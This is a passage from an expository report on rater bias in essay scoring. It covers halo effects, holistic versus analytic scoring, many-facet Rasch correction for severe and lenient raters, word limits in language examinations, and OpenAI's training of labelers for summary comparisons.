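The experiment has several weaknesses. The two answers differ in more than their errors, and Rezaei and Lovorn didn't test a corrected version of either. The averages for the polished answer cover 287 scores, but the groups described in the article account for only 156. Within those groups, education students scored the polished answer higher, at 68 to 59, while business students gave both about the same score. Even a tie is a poor result for the rubric, because the polished answer missed the question and should have lost heavily on content.

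The rubric also made the raters disagree more. The standard deviation of their scores for the same answer rose from 10–13 points to 14–15. They had no training with this rubric and no anchor papers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how it would work in a testing program. It better represents a teacher who downloads a rubric and starts marking.

### Nine scales for children's stories

These experiments used only a few texts, which the researchers had written or altered. A more recent project used 34 unaltered stories that sixth-graders learning English had written from pictures of a family meal. One begins: "The fater and the mater food, dont the Kid ried a Book." Two hundred trainee primary teachers scored four stories each on nine scales, from communicative effect to punctuation, and the researchers compared these scores with those of two experienced raters.

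Trüb, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Judgment accuracy in primary school EFL writing assessment*, found correlations of .34 to .60 between trainees' and experts' judgments, depending on the scale. The trainees judged vocabulary most accurately, and they judged spelling, grammar and punctuation more accurately than content and structure. They were stricter than the experts on most scales.

In a 2026 companion article in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues looked for halo effects in the same scores. For each scale, they predicted the trainees' scores from the experts' scores on all nine scales at once. If trainees judged grammar only by the grammar, the experts' other scores shouldn't improve the prediction. But the experts' spelling scores helped predict the trainees' scores on seven of the eight other scales, and so did their vocabulary scores. Their punctuation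 scores helped predict four.

Grammatical correctness was one of the worst cases. When the experts' spelling score was one standard deviation higher, the trainees' grammar score was 0.27 standard deviations higher. When the experts' grammar score was one standard deviation higher, the trainees' grammar score was only 0.10 higher, which could be due to chance. The trainees' scores for grammatical complexity and communicative effect also showed no clear link to the experts' scores for the same quality after controlling for the other eight.

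Some of this may not be halo. Children who spell well tend to have better grammar too. If the experts' grammar score for a story is slightly wrong, their spelling score contains extra information about the grammar, and the model will attribute some of grammar's effect to spelling. But the results agree with the experiments by Jansen and colleagues, which changed only the errors and so couldn't have this problem.

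*Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of older students' essays, is more reassuring. It analyzed 6,300 judgments by 315 trainee English teachers. An essay's language quality and content both influenced its scores for other qualities, but much less than the quality the trainees were supposed to be judging did. Trainees who spent more time on the essays and switched between them more often were more accurate.

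### How much of the overlap is real?

Analytic scores usually correlate strongly with one another. The qualities they measure are also correlated, since a student who reads a lot will probably both spell and argue better than one who doesn't. Strong correlations between scores therefore don't prove that raters can't separate the qualities, though critics sometimes take them as proof. The review *Nature and consequences of halo error* recommends a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research, because real overlap is so hard to separate from illusory overlap. Newer statistical models, such as the one Eckes and Jin (2022) applied to writing tests, are designed to separate the two.

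Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, tested for a halo effect using 2,000 responses to a seventh-grade writing task. Four groups of 40 trained raters each scored one quality: idea development, organization, voice or conventions. A fifth group scored all four. The correlations between qualities ranged from .42 to .63 when different people scored each quality and from .55 to .75 when the same people scored all of them. The average rose from .54 to .67, so trained raters do show a halo effect, but most of the correlation was present even when different people scored each quality.

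Even the lower figures may include some bias, because a rater who scores only idea development still sees the spelling. If raters in that group marked misspelled essays down, their scores would correlate with the conventions scores from another group, and the two qualities would appear to overlap more than they do. Raters do seem to do this. In experiments from the 1960s by Scannell and Marshall, which Jansen and colleagues describe, graders told to judge history essays on content alone still gave lower scores to versions with more errors. Giving each quality its own rater prevents a rater's judgment of one quality from affecting their score for another, but it doesn't remove a reaction to spelling that all raters share.

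### The case for a single score

Holistic scoring is faster, and separate scores aren't always more reliable. Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, compared the two methods on short texts by 1,365 German eighth-graders. One group of seven raters gave holistic scores, and another seven judged whether each text met each of 14 specific criteria, such as grammar or text structure. Each group had about 80 hours of training. The table shows the typical agreement between two raters, where 1 would be perfect.

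| Score | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Holistic score | .69 |
| Single analytic criterion | .46 |
| Sum of all 14 analytic criteria | .73 |

The sum of the analytic scores was about as reliable as the holistic score, but the scores on individual criteria were much less reliable. Raters agreed so poorly on vocabulary that Schipolowski and Böhme dropped it from their further analyses. This is a problem for analytic scoring as a remedy for bias, because isolating spelling requires the separate scores. Adding them up restores the reliability but brings spelling back in, unless the sum excludes it.

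The holistic group also scored content, style and language correctness (spelling and grammar) on broader scales. For the four tasks with published correlations, the holistic score correlated .94 to .98 with content, after correction for rater disagreement, but only .65 to .76 with language correctness. Errors clearly didn't dominate the holistic scores, although the content scores could contain some bias of their own.

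Other comparisons have mixed results. Bannò and colleagues found slightly better agreement for holistic scores, while some studies reviewed by Lai and colleagues found analytic scores more reliable. In *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework* (Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick, 2026), pairs of assessors gave undergraduate essays both kinds of score, using a holistic guide for 212 essays and an analytic one for 62. Neither the guide nor the kind of score made a significant difference to the marks, but experienced assessors agreed better with the final grade.

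The best argument for separate scores may be feedback. Gaudeau (2025) points out in *Beyond the Gold Standard in Analytic Automated Essay Scoring* that separate scores can show students which parts of their writing to improve, though they take raters more time and effort. But a halo effect does the most damage to feedback. A student who argues well but spells badly may get a low score for argument and then work on argument instead of spelling. Students writing in a second language are especially likely to have uneven skills like these.

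Schipolowski and Böhme's holistic group used a procedure that might reduce halo. The raters scored every text for overall quality, then content, then style, then correctness, in four separate rounds with the texts in a new random order each time. By the time they judged a text's correctness, they had probably forgotten its content score. Nobody in the study scored all the qualities in one sitting, so how much halo this prevents is unknown. The procedure requires four readings of every text, and a rater put off by bad spelling will see it in all four.

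## Correcting for severe and lenient raters with the many-facet Rasch model

Training, anchor papers and rubrics are meant to change how raters score. A testing program can instead accept that some raters are harsher than others, estimate how harsh each one is and correct the scores afterwards. The usual tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989 as an extension of a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the writer, the rater or the criterion.

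### From odds to scores

Rasch's original model was for questions with right and wrong answers. It uses odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. A student with an 80 percent chance of being right has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The natural logarithm of these odds is 1.39, in units called logits. Zero logits means an even chance. In Rasch's model, the log odds are the student's ability minus the question's difficulty.

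Essays require two changes. Essay scores have several levels, so the model compares each score with the one just below it. They also depend on the rater, so the model subtracts the rater's severity:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the writer gets score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. The writer's ability is θ, the criterion's difficulty is δ and the rater's severity is α. The threshold τₖ is how hard it is to score k instead of k − 1. Severity is the leniency c from the score equation with its sign reversed, measured in logits instead of points. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes the data as a block with a row for each person, a column for each item and a slice for each rater.

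Suppose a writer has an ability of 1.0, and the criterion difficulty and threshold are both zero. With a rater of severity 0.5, the log odds of the higher score are 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The odds are e to the power 0.5, or 1.65, so the probability is 1.65/2.65 = .62. With a rater of severity −0.5, the log odds are 1.5, the odds are 4.48 and the probability is .82. Both probabilities assume that the rater gives one of the two scores being compared.

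For a much stronger writer, with an ability of 4.0, the same two raters would give the higher score with probabilities of .97 and .99. Severity therefore matters most for writers near a threshold, and adding a fixed number of points to every score from a harsh rater would not properly correct for it.

A program finds the abilities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that best fit all the scores. Since only the differences between them affect the predictions, the analyst has to choose a zero point, usually by setting the average severity and the average criterion difficulty to zero. A rater with a severity of 0.5 is therefore half a logit harsher than the group's average. If the whole group is too harsh, a rater with a severity of zero is too harsh as well.

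### Eighteen raters of German essays

In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes applied the model to 307 essays from the October 2001 session of TestDaF, a German test for foreign applicants to German universities. Two raters independently scored each essay from 2 to 5 on overall impression, language and treatment of the task. The testing program averaged the six scores and rounded the result to a final level.

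All 18 raters were trained specialists in German as a foreign language, but their severities ranged from 2.40 to −2.24 logits, almost a third of the spread in the writers' abilities. The table shows six of them.

| Rater | Severity | Average score given | Fair average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.40 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| 13 | 2.09 | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| 15 | 1.21 | 3.58 | 3.32 |
| 10 | −1.02 | 3.48 | 3.94 |
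| 03 | −2.01 | 4.02 | 4.17 |
| 07 | −2.24 | 4.06 | 4.23 |

A rater's fair average is the score the model expects that rater to give a writer of average ability. By this measure, Rater 10 was much more lenient than Rater 15, but gave slightly lower scores because Rater 10's essays were weaker. The fair averages of the harshest and most lenient raters differ by 1.23 points, more than a whole level.

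Writers have fair averages too. A writer's fair average is the score the model expects from a rater of average severity. Eckes shows what the correction would do to individual results:

| Writer | Severity of the two raters | Plain average | Fair average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2.09 and 2.40 | 4.33 (level 4) | 4.84 (level 5) |
| 091 | 1.83 and 0.14 | 4.33 (level 4) | 4.59 (level 5) |
| 059 | −1.00 and −2.01 | 4.50 (level 5) | 4.12 (level 4) |
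| 213 | 2.09 and −2.01 | 3.83 (level 4) | 3.88 (level 4) |

Writer 111 happened to be scored by the two harshest raters, Raters 13 and 16. The writer's estimated ability was 5.38, and the threshold between a 4 and a 5 was 3.70. With an average rater, the log odds of a 5 instead of a 4 would be 5.38 − 3.70 = 1.68, which corresponds to a probability of .84. With Raters 13 and 16, the probabilities were .40 and .33.

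Adjudication wouldn't have helped this writer, because raters 13 and 16 placed the essay at levels 4 and 5, which is too close for a third reading under New York's rules. They gave the same level to 60 percent of the essays they shared, one of the highest agreement rates of any pair, partly because both were so harsh. Writer 213's raters were two levels apart, so that essay would have gone to a third reader, even though the average of one harsh and one lenient rating was already about right.

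The correction would have changed the final level of 53 writers, or 17 percent of the group, lowering 41 and raising 12. Some of these changes are uncertain because each writer's ability estimate rests on only six scores. Writer 091's estimate of 4.12, with a standard error of 0.83, is just above the 3.76 needed for an expected score that rounds to 5. Writer 111 is about two standard errors above the same boundary, so the case for changing that writer's result is much stronger.

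The same pattern appeared in another session. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) found a severity spread of 4.26 logits among 29 raters who scored 1,359 writers in April 2002. Official results in that session still used the plain average.

### Harsh but consistent

The correction assumes that a rater is equally harsh with everyone. Fit statistics test this assumption. For each score, the program divides the difference between the actual and predicted scores by the standard deviation the model predicts. It then squares these values and averages them for each rater. An average near 1 means that the rater's scores differ from the predictions about as much as expected.

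The fit statistic has two versions, outfit and infit. Outfit counts every score equally, so a few very surprising scores can dominate it. Infit gives less weight to scores that the model predicts with near certainty, which makes it less sensitive to isolated surprising scores. Linacre accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, while other researchers prefer a narrower range of about 0.7 to 1.3.

The harshest TestDaF rater had an infit of 0.93 and the most lenient 0.94, so both were consistent enough for the model to correct their scores. Rater 15 was more erratic, at 1.39, and adjusting for average severity can't correct that. The language tester Tim McNamara concluded in 1996 that trainers should aim to make each rater consistent and accept stable differences between raters "as a fact of life".

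Values well below 1 mean that a rater is too predictable. According to Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, the rater may be avoiding extreme scores or staying close to other raters' scores. A halo effect can also produce low values, because a rater who goes by a general impression gives similar scores on every criterion.

George Engelhard's 1994 study of Georgia's eighth-grade writing test is an early example of such checks. It covered 15 raters and 264 compositions from 1990. The raters differed significantly in severity, and two of them showed a halo effect. About 80 percent of all ratings were in the two middle categories, which Engelhard interpreted as a reluctance to use the extremes. This interpretation is less certain, since many eighth-graders may write middling essays. In the TestDaF data, about 70 percent of ratings were in the middle two levels, and Eckes judged the scale to be working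 as intended.

### Why raters need essays in common

Suppose Raters 1 and 2 score only essays from one school, and Raters 3 and 4 only essays from another. If the first school gets higher scores, its students may write better or its raters may be more lenient. The model fits both explanations equally well, because adding one logit to the ability of every writer at the first school and to the severity of both its raters leaves θ − α, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. Scoring more essays under the same arrangement wouldn't show which explanation is right.

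The solution is to link the raters through a chain of shared essays, so they don't all have to score the same ones. If Rater 1 shares essays with Rater 2, and Rater 2 shares others with Rater 3, the program can compare Rater 1 with Rater 3.

The regular pairs of TestDaF raters formed three separate groups of seven, eight and two raters. An eighteenth rater therefore scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. These 34 extra readings, on top of 614 regular ones, put all the raters on the same scale. But the link was weak for raters 02 and 04, who had scored only with each other. Their severity relative to everyone else depended on how the extra rater scored at most four of their essays.

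If a program can't have raters score some of the same essays, it can assign essays to raters at random and assume that each group of writers is equally able on average. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* (Uto and Aramaki, 2024) proposes using an automated scorer to connect the groups instead. A scorer that has learned from human scores to reward length would tend to overestimate the ability of a group that writes longer essays.

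### Finding the rater who likes long essays

So far each rater has one severity for all essays. To find out whether some raters favor long essays more than others do, an analyst can add an interaction term:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ + bs

Here s is the surface feature and b is how much the rater's response to it differs from the group's usual response, as in the score equation but in logits. For handwriting, s could be 1 for a handwritten essay and 0 for a typed one. A positive b would then mean the rater favors handwriting more than colleagues do.

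The Facets program can check for surface-feature bias with what Linacre, in *Dummy facets and group-anchoring for interactions*, calls a dummy facet. The analyst labels each essay as short or long, for example, and fixes the effect of both labels at zero. The labels then don't change anyone's estimated ability, but the program can still report whether a rater's scores for long essays are higher than that rater's severity would predict.

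If a rater with an average severity of zero scores writers with an ability of 1.0, and the other terms are again zero, the basic model predicts the higher score with probability .73, whatever the essay's length. If the rater gives that score to 62 percent of the short essays and 82 percent of the long ones, the interaction is half a logit in each direction. This kind of analysis is meant to detect individual differences like those Karimi found, where some raters favored handwritten essays and others typed ones.

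Eckes used the same method to look for bias related to the writer's gender. None of the 18 raters was significantly harsher on men or women than their overall severity predicted. As a group, though, women scored 0.66 logits higher than men. They may have written better essays, or the raters, who could see the writers' full names, may all have favored them to a similar degree.

The interaction analysis doesn't test this second possibility. Eckes relied on outside evidence, a meta-analysis of 165 studies that found women slightly better at verbal tasks. That supports the direction of the difference, but a shared preference could still have added to it.

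Interaction terms compare each rater with the others, so they can also identify the wrong rater as biased. Suppose four raters score the same mixture of short and long essays. Three of them add 0.8 logits for a long essay, regardless of quality, and the fourth adds nothing, so the average addition is 0.6 logits.

| Rater | Actual reward for a long essay | Reported departure from the group |
|---|---|---|
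| A | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| D | 0 | −0.6 |

Rater D is the only one who ignores length, but the analysis makes this rater look strongly biased against long essays. If Rater D scored mostly long essays and the model had no interaction term, the correction would treat the lack of extra credit for length as severity and wrongly raise those writers' scores.

### Where the shared reward goes

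The 0.6 logits that the four raters give on average don't appear anywhere in the table's last column. They end up in the writers' ability estimates, as a little algebra shows. Suppose every rater gives the same reward B for each unit of the surface feature. The scores then follow

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ + Bs − δ − α − τₖ

Each writer has written one essay, so s is a fixed number for that writer. It doesn't depend on who reads the essay or which criterion they are scoring. We can therefore combine the first two terms into a new quantity, θ* = θ + Bs, and write

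ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ* − δ − α − τₖ

This is exactly the original model, with θ* in place of θ. The program will estimate θ* and report it as the writer's ability. (The choice of zero point may shift all the abilities by the same amount, but that doesn't affect the difference between two writers.)

For example, a writer with an ability of 1.0 might write a long essay whose length adds 0.5 logits with every rater. With a rater of severity 0.5, the log odds of the higher score are 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, a probability of .73. With a rater of severity −0.5, they are 2.0, a probability of .88. A better writer, with an ability of 1.5 and a short essay that gains nothing from its length, has the same probability as the first writer with each rater. The two writers cannot be distinguished from their scores alone, and both will get the same fair average.

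The fit statistics don't change either. They depend on the gap between actual and expected scores, and the expected scores are the same whether 0.5 logits come from ability or from length. A large dataset with excellent fit is therefore compatible with any value of B, including zero. Any reward that depends only on the essay and is the same for every rater and criterion will be absorbed into θ* in the same way, even if it doesn't grow steadily with length. Researchers have also applied rater models to chatbot comparisons, where the same problem arises.

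A shared halo effect may even make the model appear to fit better. The model assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying ability. If every rater lets spelling affect the scores for argument and organization, as the trainees studied by Jansen and colleagues did, scores on the criteria will correlate more than they should, which would make them look more like measures of a single ability.

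The conclusion is weaker if the reward for length differs between criteria. If raters add 0.8 logits to a long essay's development score and 0.2 to its grammar score, the average of 0.5 still goes into the ability estimate, but the departures of 0.3 in each direction could show up as an interaction between criterion and length. An analyst would see that length matters more for development than for grammar, but this difference could be legitimate, since extra words can develop an argument without improving its grammar.

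With several essays from each writer, the program could check whether the same person gets higher scores for longer essays. This would be limited evidence of length bias, because people may write more when they have more to say, so their longer essays could also be better.

If each writer has only one essay, adding length to the model as another facet runs into the same problem as the two schools. The program could add a logit to the effect of length and subtract a logit from the ability of everyone who wrote a long essay, without changing any prediction. Winsteps' *Subsets*, a help page for Facets, describes the same difficulty with essay questions. If Mary and George answer different questions and Mary scores higher, she may be more able or her question may have been easier.

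The suggested remedy is to assume that the groups answering each question are equally able, which is reasonable if the program assigned the questions at random. It isn't reasonable to assume this of writers of long and short essays, because writers choose how much to write, and better writers may write more. Under that assumption, the whole difference between the two groups' scores would count as bias.

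Using a different statistical model doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, distinguishes methods that compare raters with one another from those that compare them with an outside standard. The many-facet Rasch model belongs to the first group, and so does a major alternative, the hierarchical rater model. The hierarchical model estimates the score each essay deserves and then how each rater departs from it. But it estimates the deserved score from the same raters' scores, so if they all reward a surface feature, that reward is included in the estimate.

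### What would expose it

Finding B requires information that the ordinary scores don't contain, such as a set of expert scores. In *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Performance Assessments* (1996), Engelhard adapted the model to measure accuracy, defined as how closely a rater matched an expert panel, instead of severity. The panel and 20 raters had scored 373 benchmark papers from a 1993 trial of Georgia's high school writing test. The raters differed significantly in accuracy.

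Engelhard, Wang and Wind later used this approach on 100 seventh-grade essays with 20 raters and three experts, in a study that Eckes (2018) introduced in the second part of *Rater effects*. The analysis measures how far a rater's score is from the experts' score. To look for a length bias, an analyst would also need the direction of the difference, because a rater who scores long essays a point too high and one who scores them a point too low are equally far from the experts. As with seeded papers, the comparison can't detect a bias that the experts share.

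An analyst can measure presentation bias without unbiased experts by having raters score the same text in handwritten and typed form, with no rater seeing both. The analyst enters the two versions in the model as if different people had written them, and the difference between their estimates is the presentation effect in logits. If the handwritten version comes out at 1.0 and the typed one at 0.6, the raters share a preference for handwriting of 0.4 logits. One text would be far too few, but the average over a few dozen would give a usable estimate. The model's severity correction prevents a harsh rater who happens to get more of the typed copies from distorting the comparison.

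A program could also type up a random half of its handwritten essays and leave the rest as they are. It would then be reasonable to assume that the two groups of writers are equally able on average, an assumption that fails when essays are grouped by length. This design needs more essays than showing raters each text in both forms, because the groups will differ somewhat by chance, but no essay has to be scored twice.

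An outside measure of writing ability may be the only practical way to test for length bias in essays that a program has already collected. The analyst could repeat what Fleckenstein and colleagues did with grades and test results, using ability estimates instead of ordinary scores. The severity correction would make the comparison fairer to writers who got harsh raters, but it wouldn't improve the outside measure.

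## Length limits in language examinations

A length limit constrains the essays rather than the raters or their scores. If every essay is about 150 words, a rater who prefers long essays has little difference in length to reward.

Length limits are common in language examinations, though usually for other reasons. A researcher compared texts written under the old and new limits in the ECL examinations, which a European consortium offers in 15 languages.

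### Shorter tasks in the ECL examinations

ECL tests candidates at levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. When it revised its writing tasks, it planned to cut the required length from 125 words to 100 at B1, from 200 to 150 at B2 and from 300 to 200 at C1. Szabó (2020), in *The Impact of Changing Writing Task Word Limits on Written Performance*, explains that the aim was authenticity, because people now do much of their writing online, where texts tend to be short. Reducing raters' bias toward long essays was not one of the reasons for the change.

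The plan raised three concerns. The tasks might become easier, since length is partly what separates the CEFR levels. Candidates might connect their sentences less well. A shorter text is also a smaller sample of what the candidate can do.

Szabó collected 119 texts from mock-exam candidates, some written to the old length limits and some to the new ones. Staff typed up the handwritten texts, and Szabó ran them through Coh-Metrix, a text-analysis program. Six measures covered how story-like each text was, how simple its sentences were, how concrete its words were, how much it repeated words and ideas across sentences, how well connectives tied it together, and how readable it would be for a language learner.

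None of the 30 comparisons (six measures on each of five tasks) was statistically significant. The closest to significance (p = .054) was at C1, where the shorter texts were somewhat more story-like.

Szabó concludes that the new limits didn't affect the level, construct or validity of the examination, but the data can't support so strong a conclusion. The groups compared had only 7 to 20 texts each, and with ten texts per group, this kind of test would miss a real difference of one standard deviation nearly half the time. The six measures also mostly describe how dense a feature is, so a 200-word text could match a 300-word text on all of them and still contain one argument fewer.

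The study provides no evidence about rater bias, because it measured text properties and nobody scored the texts. It can't show whether raters rewarded length under the old limits or would reward it less under the new ones.

ECL adopted the new limits. In its *Writing Guide*, ECL tells B2 candidates to write 150 words, try not to write fewer, and write no more than 165. The old target was 200 words, with a maximum of 220. The guide lists no penalty for going over. Its sample essay is exactly 165 words by the guide's own count, so a candidate could easily conclude that it is better to use the whole allowance.

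### What happens to text beyond the limit

IELTS requires at least 150 words for the first writing task and 250 for the second, and penalizes shorter answers, according to the British Council's *IELTS Writing Test Format*. The course provider Guided eLearning notes in *What are the word limits for IELTS Writing?* that there is no maximum. A minimum lengthens the shortest essays but still allows one candidate to write 260 words and another 400.

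PTE Academic, a computer-based English test, has a true cap on essay length. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* allots 26 points to the essay, two of them for form. An essay of 200 to 300 words can get both form points, while one of 120 to 199 or 301 to 380 words can get only one. An essay below 120 or above 380 words gets zero for form and, as a result, zero overall.

Two Cambridge organizations have less strict rules. Cambridge English's *Cambridge Benchmarking Writing Test* (2022) asks for 100 to 300 words in 40 minutes, so responses can still differ greatly in length. Cambridge International, which runs school examinations, treats its word counts as guidance. Its *How strict is the word count in each component* says there is no penalty for missing them, but that writing far too much may be "self-penalising" because long work can lose focus. That is true if raters mark down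 rambling, but the extra text could raise the score if they reward length.

A strict cap also needs an accurate count, which is hard to get from handwriting. ECL's tolerance at B2 is only 15 words. When Kobrin and colleagues had SAT essays counted twice, the two counts differed by more than two words in 23 percent of cases. Pearson's essays are typed, so a computer can apply the thresholds exactly.

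### A cap worked through with SAT figures

In the score equation, a length limit narrows the differences in s but does not change B. OpenAI has also used length limits when collecting judgments of summaries.

The SAT study shows how much this could matter, since 38 percent of the variance in total scores was associated with length. Word count and total score correlated at .62, and scores rose by about 1.3 points on average with each additional hundred words. The standard deviations were 81.5 words and 1.7 points.

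Suppose a length limit halves the standard deviation of length and all else stays the same. The score variance tied to length falls by three quarters, to 0.28, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. Total score variance falls to 2.06, and length accounts for 14 percent of it.

| Spread of length | Standard deviation of length | Standard deviation of scores | Correlation | Share of variance tied to length |
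|---|---|---|---|---|
| As on the SAT | 81.5 words | 1.70 | .62 | 38% |
| Half | 41 words | 1.43 | .37 | 14% |
| A quarter | 20 words | 1.36 | .19 | 4% |

Before the limit, an essay one standard deviation above the average length would be 163 words longer than one the same distance below it, and would score 2.1 points higher. After the limit, the differences would be about 82 words and 1.1 points, though raters still give the same credit for each word.

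A word cap must be low to halve the spread in essay lengths, because it shortens only the long essays. If SAT essay lengths followed a normal distribution and everyone who wrote more than 300 words had stopped at 300, the standard deviation would have fallen only to about 51 words, and length would still have explained 20 percent of the variance in scores. Halving the spread would have required a cap of about 270 words, which is below the average length and would have stopped 60 percent of the students.

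The assumption that all else stays the same may also fail, because raters might judge length relative to the other essays in the pile. A 165-word essay among 150-word essays could then seem as long as a 370-word essay did on the SAT. If raters adjusted completely, so that one standard deviation of length always earned the same number of points, length would still explain 38 percent of the variance in scores, the same share as without the cap.

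Perelman cites a 1990 study by Norton of essays written for a first-year psychology course, with a limit of 1,250 words and no time limit. Length explained only 1.7 percent of the variance in grades, which is consistent with the hope that a word limit weakens the link between length and score. But the students also knew their subject and had unlimited time, and either could weaken that link without a word limit.

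### Limits on pages and time

A page limit restricts space, so candidates with smaller handwriting or type can write more words and fit in another example. The limit does control how long an essay looks, which may itself matter, since SAT essays that reached the second page scored higher than others with the same word count. But it only works if it is firm, and Cambridge International lets candidates who run out of space continue in an extra booklet, which examiners also mark.

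A time limit indirectly limits length, but it makes length depend on writing speed. The average SAT writer produced nearly 12 words a minute. ECL's B2 candidates have an hour to write two texts of 150 words, which requires only five words a minute. They are writing in a foreign language, but many should reach the word limit before they run out of time, so speed should matter less.

More time tends to improve scores. In *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test* (Powers and Fowles, 1996), about 300 prospective graduate students each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60, and they scored significantly higher on the 60-minute essay.

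Duolingo's English test uses very short writing tasks. In a study by the Duolingo researchers Naismith, Attali and LaFlair, adult learners of English wrote for either 5 or 20 minutes. With 20 minutes, they wrote only twice as many words as with 5 and scored slightly higher. Scores from the two time limits were about equally reliable and agreed about equally well with results from other tests, such as IELTS.

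The extra words came from extra time, not from better writers, so the small rise in scores combines the value of the added content with any reward for length itself. If raters gave a lot of credit for length alone, doubling the word count should have raised scores more than slightly. Duolingo applied the same expectations to both conditions, but human raters may still have made allowances for texts that looked hurried.

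The agreement with IELTS is less helpful here because IELTS examiners may also reward length, and because Duolingo was researching its own product. Duolingo gives candidates one to five minutes for each independent writing task, while other tests usually have two tasks of 20 to 40 minutes. Critics say Duolingo's tasks are too short. One of them, Cushing, argues that the test's reliance on automated questions and scoring limits how fully it can represent academic English. ETS, which published Cushing's report, sells the rival TOEFL test.

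Duolingo recommends spending 20 minutes on four short tasks instead of one long one. As with Hill's essays in Pennsylvania, several pieces of writing may give a more consistent result than one, but they don't remove a shared bias toward length.

### What a limit costs

A cap on length reduces both deserved and undeserved credit for longer essays. Suppose half of the 1.3 points per hundred words on the SAT reflected better development and the other half was bias. Halving the spread of essay lengths would halve the score differences from both. The scores would contain less bias, but they would also be a weaker measure of who can develop an argument or write fluently. This is a serious loss in a language test, because the ability to produce longer texts is part of what separates one CEFR level from the next.

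A tight cap could also reward candidates who are good at cutting. O'Brien (2018), in *Applying the 'Write Short' Concept in a University Degree Assessment Strategy*, argues that short, content-rich writing is harder than long writing and takes great skill. A university may well want to measure that skill, but an examination meant to find out whether someone can write a clear letter in German may not.

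A length limit also increases the influence of other surface features. In the SAT example, everything except length accounted for 62 percent of the variance before the limit and 86 percent afterwards. If spelling had explained 5 percent before the limit, it would explain 7 percent afterwards, even if raters gave it no more weight.

Scoring rules can also influence how much candidates write. Pearson gives two points for an essay with no spelling errors, one point for a single error and none for two or more, regardless of the essay's length. A candidate who writes 300 words has 50% more chances to make a mistake than one who writes 200. Both lengths get full marks for form, so poor spellers have a reason to write the shorter essay.

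A minimum length, by contrast, encourages padding. An IELTS candidate who has made a complete argument in 220 words still needs another 30, and could add them using the stock phrases that Bejar and colleagues looked for in GRE essays. Raters who see padding in essays just above the minimum may not blame the writer, since the rules require the extra words.

### Do raters rely on length less under a cap?

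No published study seems to compare how much raters rely on length with and without a cap. The closest is *The Impact of Test Length on Raters' Mental Processes* (Nikmard and Tavassoli, 2023), in which 12 learners of English each wrote three essays, with minimums of 200, 250 and 300 words and time limits of 30, 40 and 50 minutes. Three raters scored the essays with the IELTS criteria and explained their reasons aloud.

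The researchers then counted the raters' comments on each criterion. Raters commented on how well the essays dealt with the task, for instance, 133 times for the shortest version and 134 times each for the middle and longest versions. No criterion showed a statistically significant difference, and Nikmard and Tavassoli conclude that test developers needn't worry about length influencing raters' scoring.

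That doesn't follow, because all three versions had a minimum, none had a cap, and each had a different topic. Counting comments also captures only what raters mention. A rater can praise the "well-supported ideas" of a long essay without noticing that its length made the support look better, much as Russell and Tao's raters didn't realize that they scored typed essays differently.

A better test would randomly assign raters to score either a batch of capped essays or a batch with no limit. Both groups would then score the same test essays, some unchanged and some padded by about 30 words. If both groups gave the same extra credit for padding, the result would support the assumption behind the SAT example. If the raters who had scored capped essays gave more, they would be adjusting to the narrower range of lengths, and a cap would remove less bias than calculated.

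## OpenAI's instructions to labelers for summaries and chatbot answers

In 2020 OpenAI paid people, whom it called labelers, to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. It combined a length limit with several other remedies familiar from essay scoring. Two years later it used a similar procedure to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Both projects are old for this field, but OpenAI described them in unusual detail.

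### Training labelers to agree with researchers

The summary project followed a disappointing first attempt, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). OpenAI gave a labeling company written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. OpenAI's researchers then agreed with the company's labelers on only 46 percent of summary comparisons, compared with 25 percent expected from random guessing. The labelers liked summaries that copied text from the post, so they liked the resulting model more than the researchers did.

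*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter procedure. The researchers drafted the instructions after comparing many summaries themselves and discussing disagreements with a few early labelers. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest performers.

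During the main work, 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, and OpenAI showed labelers where they had disagreed. The researchers also labeled some comparisons themselves as a check. The shared pool is similar to double scoring in an essay program, and the researchers' labels are similar to seeded papers. But a committee usually agrees on a seeded paper's score in advance, while many of the researchers' labels each reflected only one person's judgment.

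| Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers, on summaries from one small model | 77% |
| Researchers with one another, on the same kind of summaries | 73% |
| Labelers with researchers, estimated for all the training data | 73% |
| Labelers with one another, in the training data | 72% |

Guessing would give 50 percent agreement here, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 46 percent. The 2019 labelers got 28 percent of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, while the 77 percent figure is 54 percent of the way. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which probably raised agreement a little.

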